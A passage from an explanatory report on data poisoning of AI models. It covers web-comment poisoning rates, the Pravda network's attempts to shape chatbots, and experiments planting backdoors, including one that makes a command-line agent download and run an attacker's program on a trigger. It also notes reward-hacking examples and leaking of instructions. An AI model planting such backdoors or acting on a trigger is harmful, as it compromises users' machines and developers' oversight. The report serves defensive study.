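| Pages the attacker tries | – | 190,000 |
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
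| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail immediately because the pages have no comment section. An attacker whose software can recognise comment sections would post only about 6,500 comments, a number that automated spam software can easily handle.

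The filters judge a whole page, so a false comment under a decent article usually passes or fails with the article. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%. This limits what an attacker can gain by careful wording. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

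A real attacker would probably have less success than the calculation suggests. In a larger count, only about 23% of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000. The calculation also leaves out moderators and spam filters, and assumes that the next crawl will return to the same pages. Other developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3's did. Souly and colleagues also used whole documents written for the purpose, and a 38-word comment on someone else's page may have less effect.

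Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which would stop some attacks almost completely. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, rewriting preserved a false claim in ordinary language 65.3% of the time, but a string of random characters only 1.2% of the time. An attacker would then have to try about 290,000 pages to plant 250 copies of a false claim, and about 16 million to plant 250 copies of a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

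To test whether such comments influence a model, Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model chose the favoured company in 63.7% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about 2. Even this share, the smallest tested, was equivalent to roughly 10,000 comments, so the experiment does not show that 250 would change a model's answers.

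Graf and colleagues found that advertisements do not work as a way to get false data into training sets, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of websites. They found no text advertisements in 1.06 million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when it runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's software does not run that code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. A few slots contained text, but no advertiser had written it.

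### Labelling workers and shared downloads

A contractor who writes or labels training examples can insert false data without having to get past a crawler or a web filter. If 400 people contribute equally to a dataset, each supplies 0.25% of it, which is 25 times the share of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought. Reviewers check the work, but mainly for carelessness, so they may miss a deliberate falsehood that is well written. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders among those who could plausibly poison the labelling process.

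Some training data has no human author to vet. Developers have a strong model carry out tasks on real websites, then train cheaper models on recordings of what it did. If a web page misleads the strong model, the cheaper models can learn the same behaviour.

Many companies start from a dataset or pretrained model that someone else uploaded to a public hub such as Hugging Face. The uploader can poison the dataset, or train a backdoor into the model and share only the finished file. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, reports that in coding agents, which write and run programs, poisoned datasets and model files can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's commands run on the victim's computer. A person may still catch a poisoned image classifier's wrong answer, but a coding agent can act on the attacker's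 instructions itself.

An attacker may not need any training data to compromise a model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), someone with a copy of a capable model can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. A buyer could therefore inspect every training document and still receive a compromised model. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits.

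Criminals already tamper with the public sites that distribute code. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that two releases of a Microsoft library for building AI agents contained a program that stole passwords and access keys. Like the altered versions of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach, these releases contained ordinary malware that did not change what any model learned, but stolen keys could give an attacker access to a company's datasets.

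### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly because they object to AI or to the use of their work without permission. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters pictures in ways that people barely notice. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns false associations and may draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. Nightshade's creators wanted to make unlicensed pictures risky to use, so that paying artists would be the better option.

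Other attackers want to make the models too unreliable to use. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes an online movement that feeds misleading or corrupted material to future systems in the hope of doing this. Its members have an advantage over a lone attacker, since thousands of people can each post a little from ordinary accounts. But because the movement recruits in public, developers can also learn what to filter out. Its effect on commercial models is unknown. If it succeeded, it would harm anyone who relied on the models, including people who had no part in the dispute.

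### What attackers have done so far

Most of the attacks above are demonstrations. Hershkovitz lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, but two of them are research. One is a study of a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin, and the other is the work of Carlini and colleagues on LAION and Wikipedia, in which they poisoned no public data. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used their domain attack, by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed both owners and pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every image.

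The other two cases are Tay and the Pravda network. Tay was a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, it posted racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Hershkovitz cites it as proof that users can quickly redirect a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about training, because some of the worst messages were users' own words, which Tay repeated on request. Developers today also usually collect data first, then train and test a model before releasing it, so an attacker can't watch the result and adjust within minutes.

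The Pravda network is a much larger effort. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, summarises investigations into it. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read the sites, and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that they were probably meant for AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

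### Whether Pravda's text reached training data

A chatbot can pick up a Pravda article from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering a question. Developers can stop it from finding the article in a search by blocking the site. Undoing the influence of an article in the training data is much harder, because that influence is spread through the model's parameters.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated a Russian disinformation network's claims in 33% of their answers. This is the most widely quoted figure on the network, but it does not separate claims learned from training data from claims retrieved while answering. *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (Meduza, 2025) attributes the result to training data in its headline, but quotes a NewsGuard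 passage about data that chatbots retrieve.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, and none in answers about widely debunked claims. They concluded that the cause was a shortage of good sources, which they call a data void, rather than successful grooming. The citations are poor evidence about training either way, because they show what a search found. The low rate of false answers is more informative, but it is based on only 13 questions.

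Later studies suggest that the rate depends mostly on the question and its language. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants search. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), which used a larger automated audit, reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. It also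 reports that when they present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined training sources directly. In November 2024 Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each new release. If these pages survived filtering as often as those in Graf and colleagues' experiment, around 2,200 would reach a training set, well above the 250 in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. However, that backdoor depended on a trigger that ordinary text does not contain, whereas many other pages contradict what Pravda publishes about the war in Ukraine.

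DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. Its method was to give a model the opening sentence of an article and see whether the model continued with the rest word for word. This works best on a large model without post-training, and the best one available, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

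Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that falsely described American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied the article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their text by running code, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text, as it had with the advertisements.

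DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true of Common Crawl's archive and, for the RT article, of at least one model. The evidence on the Pravda network shows only that its pages are in the archive. Developers who use the archive may remove those pages before training, as TildeOpen's did. TildeOpen's developers knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda, though most large companies do not publish their filters.

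## What poisoned data does to a model

Common Crawl's archive contains thousands of pages from the Pravda network, but training on a poisoned page does not necessarily change a model. The effect depends mainly on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much poisoned text gets past the filters. Researchers measure it by training models on data they have poisoned themselves and comparing them with models trained on clean data.

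### General degradation, false beliefs and backdoors

An attacker who simply wants to make a model worse needs a great deal of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share of the training tokens and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose, compared with a matching model that had seen no poison. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

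Δ ≈ C × ε^a

*ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts that the exponent *a* is 2, because training ends near a minimum of the loss, poison shifts the parameters away from that minimum by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the loss near the minimum rises with the square of the distance. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the information in natural data is in rare examples. Even with an exponent of 1, though, the damage shrinks in proportion to the share, so a few hundred poisoned pages among billions would do no noticeable harm.

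A false belief planted by poisoning affects a model's answers on one subject and not on others. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that differ in some known fact. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations that always favoured the same product or the wrong fact. After ordinary post-training, their largest model produced an answer stating that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both states as support. Anyone who asks the question can get the false answer, which makes this kind of attack attractive to advertisers and propagandists.

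A backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in separate models. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as fluently as clean ones.

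### Share or number of documents

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the data, as most researchers did at the time. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same number of poisoned documents, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the share or the number mattered. If the share matters, large models look safe because poisoning them would take so much text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 33 billion tokens, or about 250,000 books.

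Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, so the poisoned share of the data fell as the models grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three times at each level, for a total of 72 models.

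Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. A difference above 50 meant visibly garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the difference exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

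| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the share mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The last column shows how many poisoned documents it would take to match their share of the smallest model's data, but 250 were enough to backdoor every model. Those 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens in the largest model's data. The backdoors also appeared after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. If the share had to stay constant, poisoning a model trained on 33 trillion tokens would take almost 700,000 documents, far more than a lone attacker is likely to get past the filters.

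This is probably because the trigger does not occur in the clean text, so adding clean documents does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

In other experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate (the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wants) again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The poisoned examples were somewhat less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples that the software processes before each adjustment of the parameters.

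In fine-tuning, the researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They summarised the results with a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data requires only three more. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit about as well, so it is unsafe to apply this one to much larger datasets.

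The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly use a tool when it saw a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data there was, and success became common only at about 1,000. Clean data kept the backdoor hidden but did not prevent the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

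A planted preference has no trigger, so clean text could contradict it and the share might matter more. The results of Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences for one company over a rival, suggest otherwise. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as many poisoned tokens for their largest model as for their smallest. Here are those two models' results before fine-tuning, in order of the number of poisoned tokens:

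| Poisoned tokens | Share | Parameters | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | 19.0 |

The effect grows with the number of tokens until it levels off at about 19 points, and the three models between these sizes fit this pattern with small deviations. At a share of 0.001%, by contrast, the effect ranged from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only three pairs of companies. The web also contains few statements about whether pilots prefer Boeing or Airbus, so little text contradicted the poison. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how much accurate text weakens a false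 claim, which matters for claims like Pravda's about the war in Ukraine.

### What later training removes

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so a backdoor usually has to survive post-training to do any harm. Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost removed it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This was an easy test, because the clean examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples that way.

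Zhang and colleagues used more realistic post-training, with helpful answers, refusals of harmful requests, and pairs of better and worse replies. This training removed only the backdoor for harmful requests, probably because safety training teaches models to refuse them. Even in that case, the trigger often made the model incoherent. The other planted behaviours, which the training data didn't address, survived. Some poisoned models still answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, and those with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.

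The gibberish backdoor also survived when Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but it had no clear effect at 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls between these amounts, since their attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. This agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different models and differently written documents, although Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through post-training.

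*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models. But the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who can only post on the web could not do.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

An agent that can run commands on a computer can do more serious damage than a model that only produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could take control of such an agent just by adding text to its pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text in the main experiments. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data: example conversations,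 pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks with verifiable rewards.

The backdoor was designed to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The model only had to memorise one fixed command, and the attacker could replace the program at any time. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The rare one was a string of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at Anthropic.

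An AI model wrote the poisoned documents in many styles, from forum answers to technical manuals. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command. Others presented the link between trigger and command as a fact, such as a programmer's note that a certain file path now required the command. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time when the poisoned documents were factual, but only 3.2% of the time when they were imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the factual documents teach a belief that the model can apply in any format, whereas clean post-training overwrites a memorised pattern of conversation. Factual documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

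With the rare trigger, the factual documents achieved only 10.5%. For both triggers, a test counted as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts. The average success rates for a single attempt were 50.9% with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. The 32-attempt measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success against a widely used agent, but it overstates the danger of any single encounter. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 44% of tests would include at least one success (1 − 0.982³² = 0.44). The much lower 10.5% means that the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

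Post-training made the backdoor much more effective. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model averaged 30.2% after pretraining and rose to 92.0% after the model was trained to follow instructions as an agent. Later training stages barely changed the rate. On tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command.

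The attack required far more poison than Souly and colleagues' did. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents. To get them all in through website comments, at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. With only 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command in 1.4% of tests with the rare trigger, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The effect was probably real, because the model never issued the command in the same tests without the trigger. But one run gives a poor estimate of its size, and another run with 20 times as many documents reached only 0.8%. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of model and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried.

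### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were much easier to compromise. With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite for planted preferences. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, their smallest model kept about 40% of the preference after fine-tuning on clean conversations, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

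The trigger may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues' clean post-training data probably contained few of the file paths that set off the backdoor, so training on it would have done little to weaken the connection. A preference for Boeing over Airbus has no trigger, so fine-tuning that made a model more balanced in all its comparisons would weaken that preference too. Larger models may learn this balance more thoroughly from the same data.

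The poisoned documents also differed, with Hu and colleagues covering thousands of topics in dozens of styles and Graf and colleagues repeating 40 questions and answers for each pair of companies. Varied documents probably teach a more general rule, and larger models may be better at learning it. Hu and colleagues got very different results from their two types of document, which shows that how the documents are written can matter at least as much as model size.

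The two sets of models barely overlap in size. Graf and colleagues tested models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the decline occurred in the smaller ones. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining preference rose by about a percentage point at all three shares of poisoned data, which could be due to chance. The teams also measured success differently. Graf and colleagues checked which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, so a clean model scored about 50%. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 chances to produce a command that a clean model never produced.

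Chance had a large effect on Hu and colleagues' results. With the ordinary trigger, three training runs of the middle-sized model had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. In additional single runs with the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. That pattern isn't explained by the number of poisoned documents, their share of the training data or the model's size, so the smooth rise in the main experiment may not be typical.

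The best direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who planted both backdoors and false beliefs in the same series of five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Only instruction leaking clearly increased with size. Larger models may well be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, but these experiments do not establish that vulnerability generally increases with size.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

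Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data did not produce on its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy still answered in English. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for anyone else.

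Lists of numbers can pass a language habit from one copy of a model to another because both copies start with identical parameters. Training one copy to imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's habits, an effect called subliminal learning. The longer training does not explain the backdoor, because the model never answered in German when Clarke and colleagues trained it for just as long on the poisoned lists alone. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of its answers were in German.

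The same thing happened in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where subliminal learning played no part. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The network then classified 9.8% of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

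Every poisoned list combines a number task with the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues propose that training makes whichever change is smaller, which is to connect German with number tasks, and this has no visible effect in conversation. The clean lists show that number tasks do not go with German, so only the name is left to explain it. Their simplified model gives the strength of the backdoor as:

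L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

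With plenty of matching clean data, the last term almost disappears and the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found this pattern, and pretraining always supplies plenty of clean text. However, the formula does not explain why a smaller model learned the habit from a large enough number of poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also leaves out that clean data can protect a model. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference ratings failed to create a general backdoor.

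The result also matters for a method developers use to limit bad habits. Training data sometimes contains answers that exploit a grading system instead of doing the task. Developers can add an instruction that openly asks for this behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples of this kind, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean examples without the instruction, the figure was 15.7%. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately could judge them nearly harmless, then make them more harmful by mixing them with clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested this only in fine-tuning and on small models, so it may not apply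 to pretraining.

### The size of current leading models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 120 times as many parameters and trained on more than 120 times as many tokens. If Souly and colleagues' result holds at that size, 250 documents would be enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, although they would make up only about one token in 80 million. Their result showed no sign of a limit across models that varied about 20-fold in size, which is a good reason to take the possibility seriously but weaker evidence about models more than a hundred times larger.

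Leading models also go through training stages that these experiments left out or greatly shortened. Many developers finish pretraining with a stage that favours high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Large companies also spend much longer on post-training than the 12 to 17 hours in their experiment. The longer training could erase a backdoor, or it could make the model better at acting on one, as learning to work as an agent did for their models. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs but have not tested this.

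It is also unclear whether poisoned data can teach a model more complicated behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could make a leading model steal data. Hu and colleagues came closer to such an attack, but their agent only had to reproduce a fixed command. A coding agent that inserted a different, well-hidden flaw into each program would be more dangerous, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could teach that.

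Few people outside the large companies could afford to run these experiments at full size. As a cheaper alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs, using a different amount of poisoned data for each backdoor, and check which ones still work at the end of training.

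## Military systems: scarce data, outside suppliers and deliberate deception

The language models in the experiments above learned from billions of words of general text. Armed forces use such models too, but their systems for detecting tanks, radars and missile launchers learn from far smaller collections of images and sensor recordings. Such a system may have only a few dozen pictures of one vehicle to learn from, and if they are wrong, the rest of the data contains nothing to correct the error.

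### Few examples and a changing enemy

Training images of military equipment are harder to collect than images of everyday things like cats, which a company can download. To get photographs of an enemy's newest missile launcher, an army has to wait until the enemy leaves one where a drone or satellite can see it. Most of the resulting pictures are secret, so few developers may work with them. The enemy can also make old pictures useless by repainting its vehicles or covering them with nets.

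Radar images are especially scarce. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives. It works at night and through vegetation, but only trained specialists can read the pictures, so armed forces would like software to do it. A 2022 study for the American research institute RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues), tested such software on MSTAR, a US Air Force collection from 1995 that covers ten types of vehicle. Classifiers can name more than 99% of these vehicles correctly, but each picture shows a single vehicle, centred and cropped. The study therefore used a version with the vehicles pasted into larger landscapes. Its model had to find each vehicle as well as name it, and scored 57%.

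The team also filmed a Jeep from a drone in high desert and ran the footage through three models trained on different datasets of overhead images. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often classified the Jeep as a building, even before anyone tried to deceive it.

Armed forces have enormous amounts of raw data. In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) quote two intelligence specialists who say that people have too much data to search, but too little that is accessible enough to be useful. One reason is that each service builds its own equipment and formats. For example, the US Air Force's F-35 fighter and the Army's ground vehicles cannot exchange information effectively without extra equipment in between.

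### Where the training data come from

The Department of Defense started Project Maven, the best-known American programme, in 2017 to develop software that could pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. People first had to draw a box around each object in the footage and name it. Google passed some of this labelling to a crowdwork company called Figure Eight, and later left the project after its employees protested. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Figure Eight's workers earned as little as a dollar an hour and did not know they were helping a military project.

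In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of Maven, announced a data-labelling programme worth about $700 million. Only people with security clearances may label secret images, which keeps out most strangers but limits the workforce. People with clearances can still make mistakes or work for the enemy.

The war in Ukraine has probably produced the largest collection of recent combat recordings. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of it. Kot and colleagues explain that flight logs also help manufacturers build drones that cope better with enemy jamming, because the logs show how it disrupted the link between a drone and its operator. But if neither the crew nor the labeller notices a well-hidden vehicle in a recording, a model trained on it learns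 to treat the vehicle as part of the landscape.

Ukraine wants to control how others use this material. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system through which allies could train their own models on Ukrainian combat data, according to Reuters. Foreign companies working in the country also collect their own data. Kot and colleagues warn that unless the government sets common formats and asserts its rights, each company will build a separate store that Ukraine's forces cannot use. *Battlefield Data for AI*, a blog post by the data vendor Pangeanic, argues that wartime necessity does not give companies a permanent licence to use the recordings after the war in products such as delivery drones or city cameras.

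Armed forces often use commercial language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The military did not choose the web pages, books and contractors' answers that such a model learned from. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems. Anyone can buy access to the public version of a model and question it to recover some of its training data, which may help in attacking a military version built on it. They also worry that personal information in the training data could help armed forces anywhere find and target people.

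In 2024, Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* quoted Jennifer Swanson, who oversaw software for the US Army, calling any commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today". That is plausible if she meant that the models have absorbed some propaganda, but nobody has shown that they contain backdoors meant for use in war. Swanson worried more about "regular" AI, her term for the algorithms that soldiers will use to make decisions in battle.

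A supplier may also object to what the military does with its product. CSET describes growing disagreements between AI companies and the Pentagon over human oversight and over the use of models such as Claude for surveillance and weapons. An army that lost access to a model it had fine-tuned would keep its own data but would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on another model.

### Who controls battlefield data

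Modern weapons and vehicles record data about their own use, which often goes to the manufacturer. Kot and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the Pentagon often cannot access data from systems it subscribes to or builds with industry. One cause is that Pentagon contracts do not consistently require companies to provide the software interfaces it would need. The British defence ministry has also complained that suppliers hold much of its data and that it has to pay to have that data updated.

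American law usually bases the government's rights over technical data on who paid to develop the product. If the government paid for everything, it can use and share the data without limit, but private funding can severely restrict its rights. Start-ups often develop a product with investors' money before they sell it to the military, so the rule tends to favour them.

A sole supplier could also go bankrupt, or its owner could disagree with a government's plans, as when Starlink refused to switch on satellite service for a Ukrainian offensive. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor the performance of the proprietary systems it buys. If only the manufacturer can see how often a target-recognition system is wrong, the army may not notice that a new version is worse.

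Companies have reason to resist handing over their data because they invest heavily in their models and analysis tools and fear that a ministry could copy the work or pass it to a competitor. Kot and colleagues accept that compulsory sharing could discourage investment. They propose treating battlefield data as an artificial club good, which many members can use without using it up, but from which the owner can exclude everyone else. Defence ministries would run the club and decide who may join and on what terms.

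Few governments have come close to this. Kot and colleagues reviewed NATO and its members, along with Australia and New Zealand, and found that all recognised the value of battlefield data, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies that gave them some control over it. Germany's policy applied to a single fighter aircraft programme, and only the American policy was meant to use the data to develop AI. A shared store could also spread one corrupted dataset to every member.

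### From a false label to a commander's decision

Suppose an army wants software that finds a new enemy missile launcher in drone video. This example uses invented numbers to show how an error could pass through every stage unnoticed.

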